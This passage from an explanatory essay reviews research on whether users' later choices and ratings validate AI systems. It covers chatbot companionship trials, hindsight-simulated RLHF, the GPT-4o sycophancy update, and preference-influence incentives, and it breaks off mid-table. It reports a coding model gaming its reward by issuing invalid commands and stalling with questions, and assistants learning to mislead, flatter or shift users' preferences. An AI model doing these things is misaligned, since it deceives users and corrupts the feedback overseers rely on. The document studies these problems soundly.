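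Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. That is more than double the measured effect of the limits because, in their model, less use today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The model represents habit as a stock, s, which grows with use, x, and fades over time:

s_next = ρ(s + x)

Suppose each unit of this stock adds k minutes to daily use. If we ignore anticipation, the reductions of 56, 19 and 12 minutes fit a ρ of about 0.29 and a k of about 1.16. A direct cut of 22 minutes would then grow to 37 minutes by the fourth three-week period and eventually to 42, which is close to the researchers' figure.

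But the measured effect of the limits shrank slightly over the twelve weeks, to 19 minutes in the last week. The researchers suggest that participants may have lost some motivation, which could have hidden the effect of a weakening habit. The 31% therefore depends on the model in a way that the 22 minutes do not. It also averages over very different people. The researchers attribute less than 10 minutes a day to self-control problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

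People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. In their 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, and cite estimates that individual platforms are worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to American users.

### Users who would prefer that a platform did not exist

Economists often estimate such values by asking how much a person would have to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this method leaves out the harm a popular product can do to people who don't use it. A student who leaves the platform where her friends make plans loses the posts she enjoyed and also stops hearing about the plans.

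This can reverse the result. Suppose a platform keeps a student up at night, so that using it leaves her $10 a month worse off than if it didn't exist. Being the only one of her friends to leave would make her $50 a month worse off than if it didn't exist. She would then demand $40 a month to leave, and a researcher would record that the platform benefits her by that amount, even though she would pay $10 a month for it to disappear.

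Bursztyn and colleagues studied TikTok and Instagram in experiments where American college students had money at stake. Both platforms appeared to benefit students by the standard measure, but the estimated benefit became a loss once the researchers counted the effects on non-users. They call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer that the platform did not exist.

The later-choice test cannot detect this kind of trap. Even if the student has years of experience, plenty of time and no problem with self-control, she will choose to stay every month, and she will be right to, given what her friends do. She would prefer that everyone leave, but no individual can choose that, so a time limit would not give her what she wants either. A tester can discover this preference only by asking about it separately, for instance with a question about what she would pay for the whole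 college to leave together.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Research on AI companions raises a different possibility, that people increasingly want something they enjoy less and less. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but they can separate, most severely in drug addiction. A developer who rewards a system for keeping users is measuring something closer to wanting than to liking.

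Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots. They recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population by age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was one of five versions of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers made these versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model's answers in a particular direction when added to its internal activity. Adding the vector made the model more relationship-seeking, so it joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in becoming close to the user. Subtracting the vector made it formal and distant.

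The researchers randomised which version of the chatbot people used, whether each person discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after every conversation. The results below compare the two warmer versions with the two colder ones.

| Measure | Lead of the warmer versions | Change over the month |
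|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points on average | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points, not significant | No clear change in the lead |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points on average | Sadness rose in all groups, faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points on average | The feeling faded in all groups, faster with warmer versions |
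| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points at the end | Measured only at the start and end |

The warmer versions' lead in engagement shrank over time, as their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session and those of the colder versions rose by 0.19. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation, as companies typically do when they collect training data, would correctly predict which kind participants would find more engaging after a month, but would overestimate the size of the lead almost threefold.

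Engagement, sadness at parting and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the model was moderately relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was closer to this level than to any of the other four levels they had tried. Part of the effect may come from flattery, because in separate tests the steering vector also made the model much more likely to agree with users.

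Participants' attendance reveals little about what they wanted, because the researchers were paying them. To observe a freer choice, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. These people had also reported more sadness at parting, 66 points compared with 36 for the rest.

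The goodbyes are weaker evidence about warmth. People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but they also did so fairly often to the coldest one, so overall the warmer versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes. Some people probably said goodbye only out of politeness. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

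The researchers estimated trends in each person's liking and wanting to see whether the two diverged. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging the person found the chatbot, and wanting by how sad the person felt at the end of each week.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

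Kirk and colleagues see signals of dependency in the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell, but that label may be too strong for many of them. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny rise counted the same as a large one. Sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without being dependent on it.

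Warmth also did not cause most of these cases. The researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, or about 4 per 100. They estimate one extra case for every 11 people who had both a warmer version and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither. That combination is closer to how people use AI companions, and the effect is large enough to matter in a product with millions of users.

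Warmth had no detectable effect on well-being after a month. The groups with warmer and colder versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small differences. Participants felt better right after talking to a warmer version, but this benefit shrank over the month. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

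These comparisons are all between people who talked to a chatbot, so they don't show how a month of conversations compares with none. As a comparison group, Kirk and colleagues used a separate study in which 1,506 people had a single session and about 87% of them returned for a follow-up survey roughly a month later. They drew both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to the studies. People who discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who discussed emotional topics had about the same. The odds of saying goodbye were also twice as high after a month as after one session. Either difference might partly reflect who was willing to sign up for a month of daily conversations.

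### Choosing AI for personal matters

Participants' wish for future companionship might not affect whom they turn to with a problem. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked about this more directly in a 28-day trial with OpenAI, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

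| Daily topic | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The control group also used ChatGPT every day, so the shift seems to come from the personal conversations and not from using AI in general. Most people still chose a human at the end, but about one in ten of the personal-topics group gave up the human option, even though choosing a chatbot did not require it.

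The groups' starting preferences are a reason for caution. Randomised groups should start out similar, yet 31.6% of the personal-topics group already chose AI, against 20.2% of the control group. Chance would rarely produce such a gap among 981 people in three groups of similar size. The researchers had enrolled 2,539 people and excluded some, including those who missed too many tasks or surveys. People who disliked discussing their problems with a chatbot may have dropped out of the personal-topics group more often than the control group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences and still found a clear effect, but the adjustment can't fully correct for losing the people least likely to come to prefer AI.

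The shift was also greater among people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed affection. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so the chatbot's behaviour may partly reflect how much support each person sought.

Everyone in the month-long trial had to talk to an AI. Shi and colleagues ran two shorter experiments to study what happens when people get a partner they did not want. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them a partner for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

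Among people who had asked for an AI, those who got one enjoyed the conversation about 1.1 points more on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. Among people who had asked for a human, those who got an AI did not enjoy the conversation significantly more, though they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI. A developer who tests an AI's emotional support only on people who sought it out would therefore overestimate how much others would like it.

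After the conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues describe these choices as path-dependent, meaning that past experiences shape them. At the start, 67.7% of the group that talked to an AI had already wanted one, so that group's preference for AI rose by only about two points. In the group that talked to a human, it fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again.

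### Learning what one likes, or forming a habit

That result suggests a harmless explanation for at least some of these changes. People may have learned what they like. Participants who talked to a stranger found the stranger less judgemental than they had feared, and those who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Correcting such beliefs should make a later choice more trustworthy. The same explanation could apply to the month-long trial, where people changed their minds about discussing personal matters with an AI only if they had a chance to try it.

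However, the effect of the five-minute conversation in Shi and colleagues' study might have faded if they had waited a month before asking their question. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the early appeal of a warm chatbot partly wore off over a month of ratings. In their single-session study, talking to a warmer version had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later.

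Learning explains less well why liking and wanting separated. A person who discovers that a chatbot is duller than it first seemed should want it less. But the warmer versions were still slightly more engaging than the colder ones after a month, so it was reasonable for people who had the warmer versions to want more AI companionship than people who had the colder ones. The individuals whose liking fell while their wanting rose are harder to explain, though some of them may have been misclassified because of noise.

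Two findings in the social media trial favour habit over learning as the explanation. The effect of the bonus faded from 19 minutes to 12 within weeks, whereas a lesson about how little one misses Facebook should last longer. Participants also predicted beforehand that they would use the apps less after the paid weeks. People can predict that a habit will weaken, but they can't usually predict which way a discovery will change their minds, because if they could, they would have changed their minds already. But Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that what they call habit formation may include learning or useful investment. For example, someone who took up running during the paid weeks has a good reason to scroll less afterwards, and could have planned to do so.

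A trial designed to separate learning from habit would need measurements that the existing AI trials mostly lack.

| Measurement | If people are learning | If people are forming a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again after several weeks without the chatbot | The new preference mostly lasts | The new preference fades |
| Randomly assign 5 sessions or 20 | Most of the change comes in the first few sessions | The change keeps growing with use |
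| Ask before each session how enjoyable it will be | The wish to return follows expected enjoyment | The wish to return grows even if expected enjoyment falls |
| Give newcomers an accurate account of the experience | Their choices move the same way as those of people who tried it | Their choices hardly change |

Each measurement has weaknesses, because people forget lessons as well as habits and some experiences are hard to convey in words. A preference may also reflect attachment to a particular chatbot, which is neither learning nor habit. Attachment can make it reasonable to mourn a loss without showing that starting was a good idea, as in Harman's example of the mother who is glad she had her child.

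Asking again after a break is probably the most practical of the four. Both AI trials asked their final questions while participants' daily use was still recent. A future trial could give everyone a chatbot for a month, randomly assign half of them to three weeks without it, and then ask everyone whom they would turn to with a personal problem. If the people who had the break went back to preferring humans and the others did not, the preference for AI would depend on continued use, and a developer should not treat it as settled evidence of what those people value.

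## Chat assistants: immediate approval and later regret

The attachments in those trials took weeks to form. Advice can fail much faster, sometimes as soon as a person acts on it, but a rating they gave at the end of the conversation can't reflect the result. Chat companies still collect many of their ratings then, while the user can still press a thumbs-up button.

### Why an early rating can reward a misleading answer

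In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to value a conversation with an assistant. Its foresight value is the benefit the user expects when the conversation ends, given her beliefs at that point. Its hindsight value is the expected benefit according to a separate model of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant told her.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The listing for one set doesn't give its resolution, but one in five sets like it has 8K. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one is worth -1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

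| What the assistant tells her | Her estimate that the set has 8K | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resolution is unknown and 8K is unlikely | 20% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| The set has 8K | 90% | Buys | 0.8 | −0.6 |

In standard RLHF, the evaluator rates the conversation when it ends, which favours the false answer. This happens even if nobody designs the assistant to deceive, because high hopes raise the score. If the evaluator rates the conversation after learning the outcome, the honest answer scores higher.

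Making real people live with the results of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical. Liang and colleagues simulate the results instead, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome, such as whether the set has 8K.
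3. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the outcome compares two such shopping trips and picks the one with the better service.
4. The developer trains the assistant on these comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

The developer can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making bigger promises. The world model may still be wrong. If it estimated a 40% chance of 8K, the false answer would score −0.2 and still lose, but at 60% it would score 0.2 and win. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for creating false expectations, but training could still teach an assistant to exploit world-model errors that the assistant didn't cause.

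In the simulations, even a rough world model helped. Liang and colleagues defined a customer's true utility as −1 if she bought a product that failed her requirement and 0 if she bought nothing. If the product was suitable, true utility was the lowest suitable price divided by the price she paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1. When they trained a small Llama model on immediate feedback, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. When a model ten times larger served as the world model and provided hindsight, the rating was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. When the small model served as its own world model, true utility was 0.12.

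It also matters how much of the future the evaluator sees. If she sees the first n periods, the gap she observes between two assistants can differ from the true gap by at most:

γⁿ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest benefits possible in one period, and γ is the share of a benefit's value that remains after a one-period delay. Suppose the benefit can vary by one unit a month and γ is 0.9. Two assistants can then differ by at most 10 units overall, and the observed gap could still be off by 9 units after one month, 2.8 after a year, and 0.2 after three years. A buyer can see a television's resolution on the first evening, but the effects of changing careers or ending a relationship may take years to appear.

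The proof also assumes that the user's preferences stay the same. If an assistant persuaded the shopper that she had never needed 8K, she would be happy with the wrong TV even in hindsight.

### Two hundred shoppers with a fixed requirement

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Each person had one shopping task with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy, and they rated the assistant from 1 to 5 immediately afterward. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

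| Measure | Standard RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from the keep-or-return choice | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have found almost no difference between the assistants. Among people who used the RLHS assistant, higher first ratings went with better purchases, but among people who used the standard assistant there was no detectable relationship. A company that finds that ratings reflect users' interests therefore can't assume they will continue to, because training on those ratings may change that.

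The study has some weaknesses. Only buyers could keep or return something, so the study could not count regret among people whom the assistant wrongly talked out of a good purchase. Participants did not spend their own money on the products, and the typical session lasted five minutes. A language model acting as the evaluator gave the training feedback, although its preferences matched the majority view of human volunteers in all ten scenarios the researchers checked.

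The task also suited the later-choice test unusually well. The researchers fixed each person's need in advance, so neither experience nor the assistant's persuasion could change what counted as a good purchase. Within minutes, before any habit could form, the product's specifications showed buyers whether their purchase met that need, and they could return it without effort. The woman on the statistics course has none of these advantages. Even if she enrolled to understand the reports at work, she may discover after a month that she cares more about something else, and she can't look up whether the course was worth her evenings.

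Even in the shopping task, an evaluator with hindsight could miss a problem. In one simulated case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and she bought it. She overpaid by $180 but had no cause for regret, because the dishwasher had the racks she wanted. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to what they call partial hindsight, in which the evaluator doesn't learn about the options the customer passed over. They also tested oracle hindsight, which reveals everything, but people outside a simulation seldom get that much information.

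### Approval and regret in real conversations

People who ask an assistant about their own lives rarely have a requirement that anyone can check the answer against. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the transcripts and summarise groups of similar ones. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which a conversation has if it could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values.

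Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of risk. Some of these users may have been grateful for a patient listener, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. But a company looking for these problems would find them less often in thumbs-down conversations than in thumbs-up ones.

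Some of the 1.5 million transcripts also showed what users did next. In 0.018% of them, or about one in 5,600, users appeared to have acted against their own values. One group of about 50 had messaged romantic interests, former partners or relatives using words that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. The group's summary includes illustrative phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

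In another 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a distorted view of reality. In one group of about 50, people had come to believe in things like coordinated surveillance or vast fraud, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of them kept these beliefs and expressed no regret.

The thumbs ratings showed a similar split. Approval was above average for conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs, but well below average when they had acted or made judgments that conflicted with their own values.

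The difference in regret between users who sent scripted messages and users who adopted false beliefs comes partly from the researchers' method, so it doesn't show that people regret messages more quickly than beliefs. A user's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers often had to rely on her regret to tell that an action didn't fit them. They would not have counted someone who sent a scripted message, damaged a friendship and never noticed the connection. A false belief is easier to detect without regret, because the user may describe acting on it. The cases of continued belief still show that a person can act on bad advice, suffer for it and remain satisfied with the assistant.

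### What a lack of regret shows

A user's regret appears in these data only if she recognises that something went wrong, connects it with the assistant's advice, and returns to the same conversation to mention it. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their figures as probable lower bounds. They found no cases in the 1.5 million conversations where a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't her own, but they do not take this as evidence that none occurred.

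Expressed regret is evidence of a problem, but silence is much weaker evidence that all is well. How much weaker depends on how many harmed users would speak up. Suppose that a piece of advice harms one in ten of the people who follow it, and that 1% of the unharmed express regret anyway:

| Share of harmed users who express regret | Chance of harm if a user expresses regret | Chance of harm if she doesn't |
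|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 77% | 7% |
| 5% | 36% | 9.6% |

The top row resembles the shopping task, where every buyer learned whether her purchase was suitable, so her satisfaction was evidence that it was. The bottom row is closer to the case of someone convinced that she is under surveillance. Her silence hardly changes the estimate from its starting point of 10%. An assistant that made its errors harder to notice would move more users into this row.

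Regret doesn't prove that the advice was bad either. A woman may send an honest, carefully considered message, get a cruel reply and wish she had never written it. It therefore matters whether she regrets the message itself ("It wasn't me") or what followed ("he blocked me"), which she might have risked knowingly.

### What the GPT-4o update showed about users' signals

Users' approval changes an assistant only if a company trains on it or uses it to choose between models. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also favoured disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer the reward model scored highest. Selecting from more answers didn't much change how often the selected answer was disempowering. The reward model didn't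 push Claude towards such answers or reliably push it away from them.

OpenAI had a worse experience in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o. The company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

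The user signals that persuaded OpenAI to launch the update came from a small trial, which measured people's ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and how they used the product. Most of the company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It makes no such claim about a thumbs-up. A developer could therefore treat the two differently in training, using thumbs-down ratings to find failures and giving thumbs-up ratings less weight as a reward.

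In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the launch, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that would help depends on how the company measures satisfaction. The Decoder reported that users had returned more often to a flattering candidate version, so a measure based on return visits could have favoured the same mistake. Asking people what they think of a piece of advice after they have acted on it would be closer to Liang and colleagues' method. In a fuller account, OpenAI added a safeguard that doesn't depend on users' choices, committing to block a launch over expert testers' concerns about a model's behaviour even when the user data look good.

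### Coming back for flattering advice

The GPT-4o episode doesn't show how much of the model's appeal came from agreement, because the update changed several things at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, isolated the effect of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved of it.

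People who talked to the agreeable version considered themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it for similar questions.

The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts based on cases where a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a single reply and then wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

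The community's verdicts provide a fallible standard for judging the imaginary conflicts. The live conversations had no such standard, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also compared flattering replies only with critical ones, leaving out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the 13% difference could therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery.

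Willingness to return is also a weaker measure than it may seem. Participants reported it immediately after the conversation, before they had apologised to anyone or decided not to, so they were stating an intention without knowing how things would turn out. A follow-up a month later could ask whether they had made peace with the other person and would still go back to the chatbot. Even those answers might be hard to interpret, because a participant who had accepted the chatbot's view and then lost a friend could blame the friend and might trust the chatbot even more.

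### Training on edits that survive

Programmers who use a coding assistant provide more information than a rating, because the software records whether they accept a suggestion, ignore it, rewrite it, or delete it an hour later. Companies that make these tools have described in varying detail how they use such records.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for Copilot, its coding assistant, increased "accepted and retained characters" by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Counting retained characters improves on counting acceptances alone. If a programmer accepts a 100-character suggestion to see how it looks and then deletes 60 characters, the acceptance rate still counts it as a success, while the retained count includes only the 40 characters left. But retained characters can also rise simply because suggestions get longer, so neither measure is enough by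 itself.

GitHub reports these results but doesn't necessarily use them as training rewards. It does use reinforcement learning for another Copilot feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, the company began training on prompts, outputs and feedback from individual subscribers who don't opt out in April 2026. Business customers are exempt, so the data may underrepresent people who write code for large companies.

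*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model on users' responses. The company turns these responses into rewards, adjusts the model, runs automated tests for regressions and releases a new version, all in about five hours. In live comparisons, this training increased how often the model's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

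Both measures come closer to hindsight than a thumbs-up does, because programmers can run the code before they respond. The task also shares some advantages of the shopping study, since the programmer usually has a goal and can test whether the code meets it. But an edit may also survive because nobody has looked at it again, just as workers can stay in a savings plan by default without ever deciding to.

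Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways in which training went wrong. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid commands as failures.

The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are often useful, so no single conversation looked suspicious, but the overall rate of editing was falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

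Both times, the model raised its score by turning likely failures into cases that nobody scored. The same could happen with any measure of regret that covers only people who acted on advice. For instance, an assistant trained to minimise returned purchases could succeed by talking hesitant customers out of buying anything. A developer can guard against this by tracking how many people the measure leaves out and finding out what happened to some of them.

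Cursor's users typically respond to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect responses to become rarer but clearer as coding agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work rather than single changes. That feedback should be closer to what users care about, but a programmer who approves a finished program may still take months to discover a security flaw in it.

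## When the system shapes the choices used to judge it

An AI system can influence what a person wants, whereas a security flaw exists in code whether or not the programmer finds it. If an assistant praises a statistics course to a woman for a month, it may change what she wants. If she then chooses the course, her choice will seem to prove that the assistant understood her all along.

### How influence can look like accuracy

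Suppose an assistant predicts that each of 200 people would rather take an evening course than keep their evenings free. It recommends the course to 100 of them, picked at random. A month later, 70 of the people who got the recommendation choose the course, as do 50 of the 100 who did not get it.

A company that looked only at exposed users would report that the assistant was right 70% of the time. Without any influence, it would have been right 50% of the time, the same as chance. The other 20 points come from all the recommendation's effects, including telling people about a course they had never heard of. The 70% is still a correct forecast of what exposed users choose, but it is poor evidence that the assistant had discovered what they already wanted.

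The 20 points are also a net figure. The recommendation may have led 20 people to choose the course and deterred nobody, or led 30 to choose it and deterred 10. Either way, nobody can tell which of the 70 would have chosen the course anyway.

The error can grow if the company retrains the assistant on the exposed users' choices. The new version will estimate that 70% of such people want the course and recommend it more confidently. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar loop in media use, where people's views guide what they read, which in turn changes their views. A user's next prompt to an assistant may likewise reflect its earlier replies. Other experiences can weaken the loop, so it need not escalate.

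### Whose evaluation counts when a person changes

Engineers usually model a system that acts over many steps as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for what happens next, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process:

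M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of situations in the outside world, and A is the set of actions open to the system.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in. A state of mind θ includes her preferences, beliefs and moods, and anything else that affects her evaluations.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step.

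A person can score the same step differently in two states of mind, so someone has to decide which score counts. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind.

| Bob's state of mind when he scores the step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
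|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Three ways of adding up these scores over H steps differ only in which Bob does the scoring:

real-time reward = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)  
initial reward = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)  
final reward = Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Under real-time reward, Bob scores each step as he is when it begins. Under initial reward, the Bob from before the first step scores everything, and under final reward, the Bob who exists at the end does. If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals are:

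| Objective | Nothing, 1 step | Influence, 1 step | Nothing, 3 steps | Influence, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 10 | −100 | 30 | 100 |
| Initial | 10 | −100 | 30 | −300 |
| Final | 10 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Real-time reward favours influence from the third step, when two scores of 100 outweigh the first score of −100. Final reward favours it even over a single step. After the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the changed Bob scores the act that changed him, and final reward does not count natural Bob's score. If natural Bob rated the first step at −1,000, real-time reward would not favour influence until the thirteenth step, but the final-reward totals would stay the same.

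Final reward is the formal counterpart of the later-choice test, because in both, the person at the end judges everything that came before. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF for language models similar, since annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Comparing 100 with 10 assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, an assumption that Pettigrew's averages of past and future selves also require. A yes-or-no test would not need this assumption, but both policies would pass it, since each Bob approves of how the system treated him. The test could not detect that one policy had produced the approval.

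Bob's conversion looks like manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues give a more benign example with exactly the same payoffs and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but she is glad of them once she has energy. A rule that uses only the payoffs and transitions therefore can't allow Diana's nudges while forbidding Bob's conspiracy theories.

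### What changes when a system plans further ahead

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it changes the person's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In symbols, with π* for any such policy and π_noop for a policy of always doing nothing:

P(path of θ | π*) ≠ P(path of θ | π_noop)

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a condition under which real-time reward must create such an incentive. It covers finite cases in which a person has two possible states of mind, chance plays no part, and a particular action moves her permanently from one to the other. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. Influence is optimal for any sufficiently long planning horizon H if some policy π satisfies:

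r̄(π, s′, θ_changed) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_original) > ε

Here s′ is the situation just after the influence, ε is a positive number, and the maximum covers all policies π₀ that never change her. In words, if changing her makes her even slightly easier to please in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will do so.

If Bob's conversion were permanent, the averages would be 100 with conversion and 10 without. Converting him loses 110 points on the first step (−100 instead of 10) and gains 90 on each later step, so it comes out ahead within two more steps. If the gain were only 1 point a step, it would take 110 steps to break even. A one-time loss can delay influence, but the later gains always exceed it over a long enough horizon.

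A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it may end before influence can increase the system's reward. But it also leaves out long-term harms. Clickbait gets a click now and makes readers distrust later recommendations, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon could also reward a system for building an addictive habit over several weeks.

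### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Best treatment of natural Bob over three steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence him | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence him | Earlier objections never count |
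| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in whatever views she began with |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Do nothing | No credit for helping her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave her development unchanged | Do nothing | May leave the system little it can do |
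| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Allows quick influence such as clickbait |
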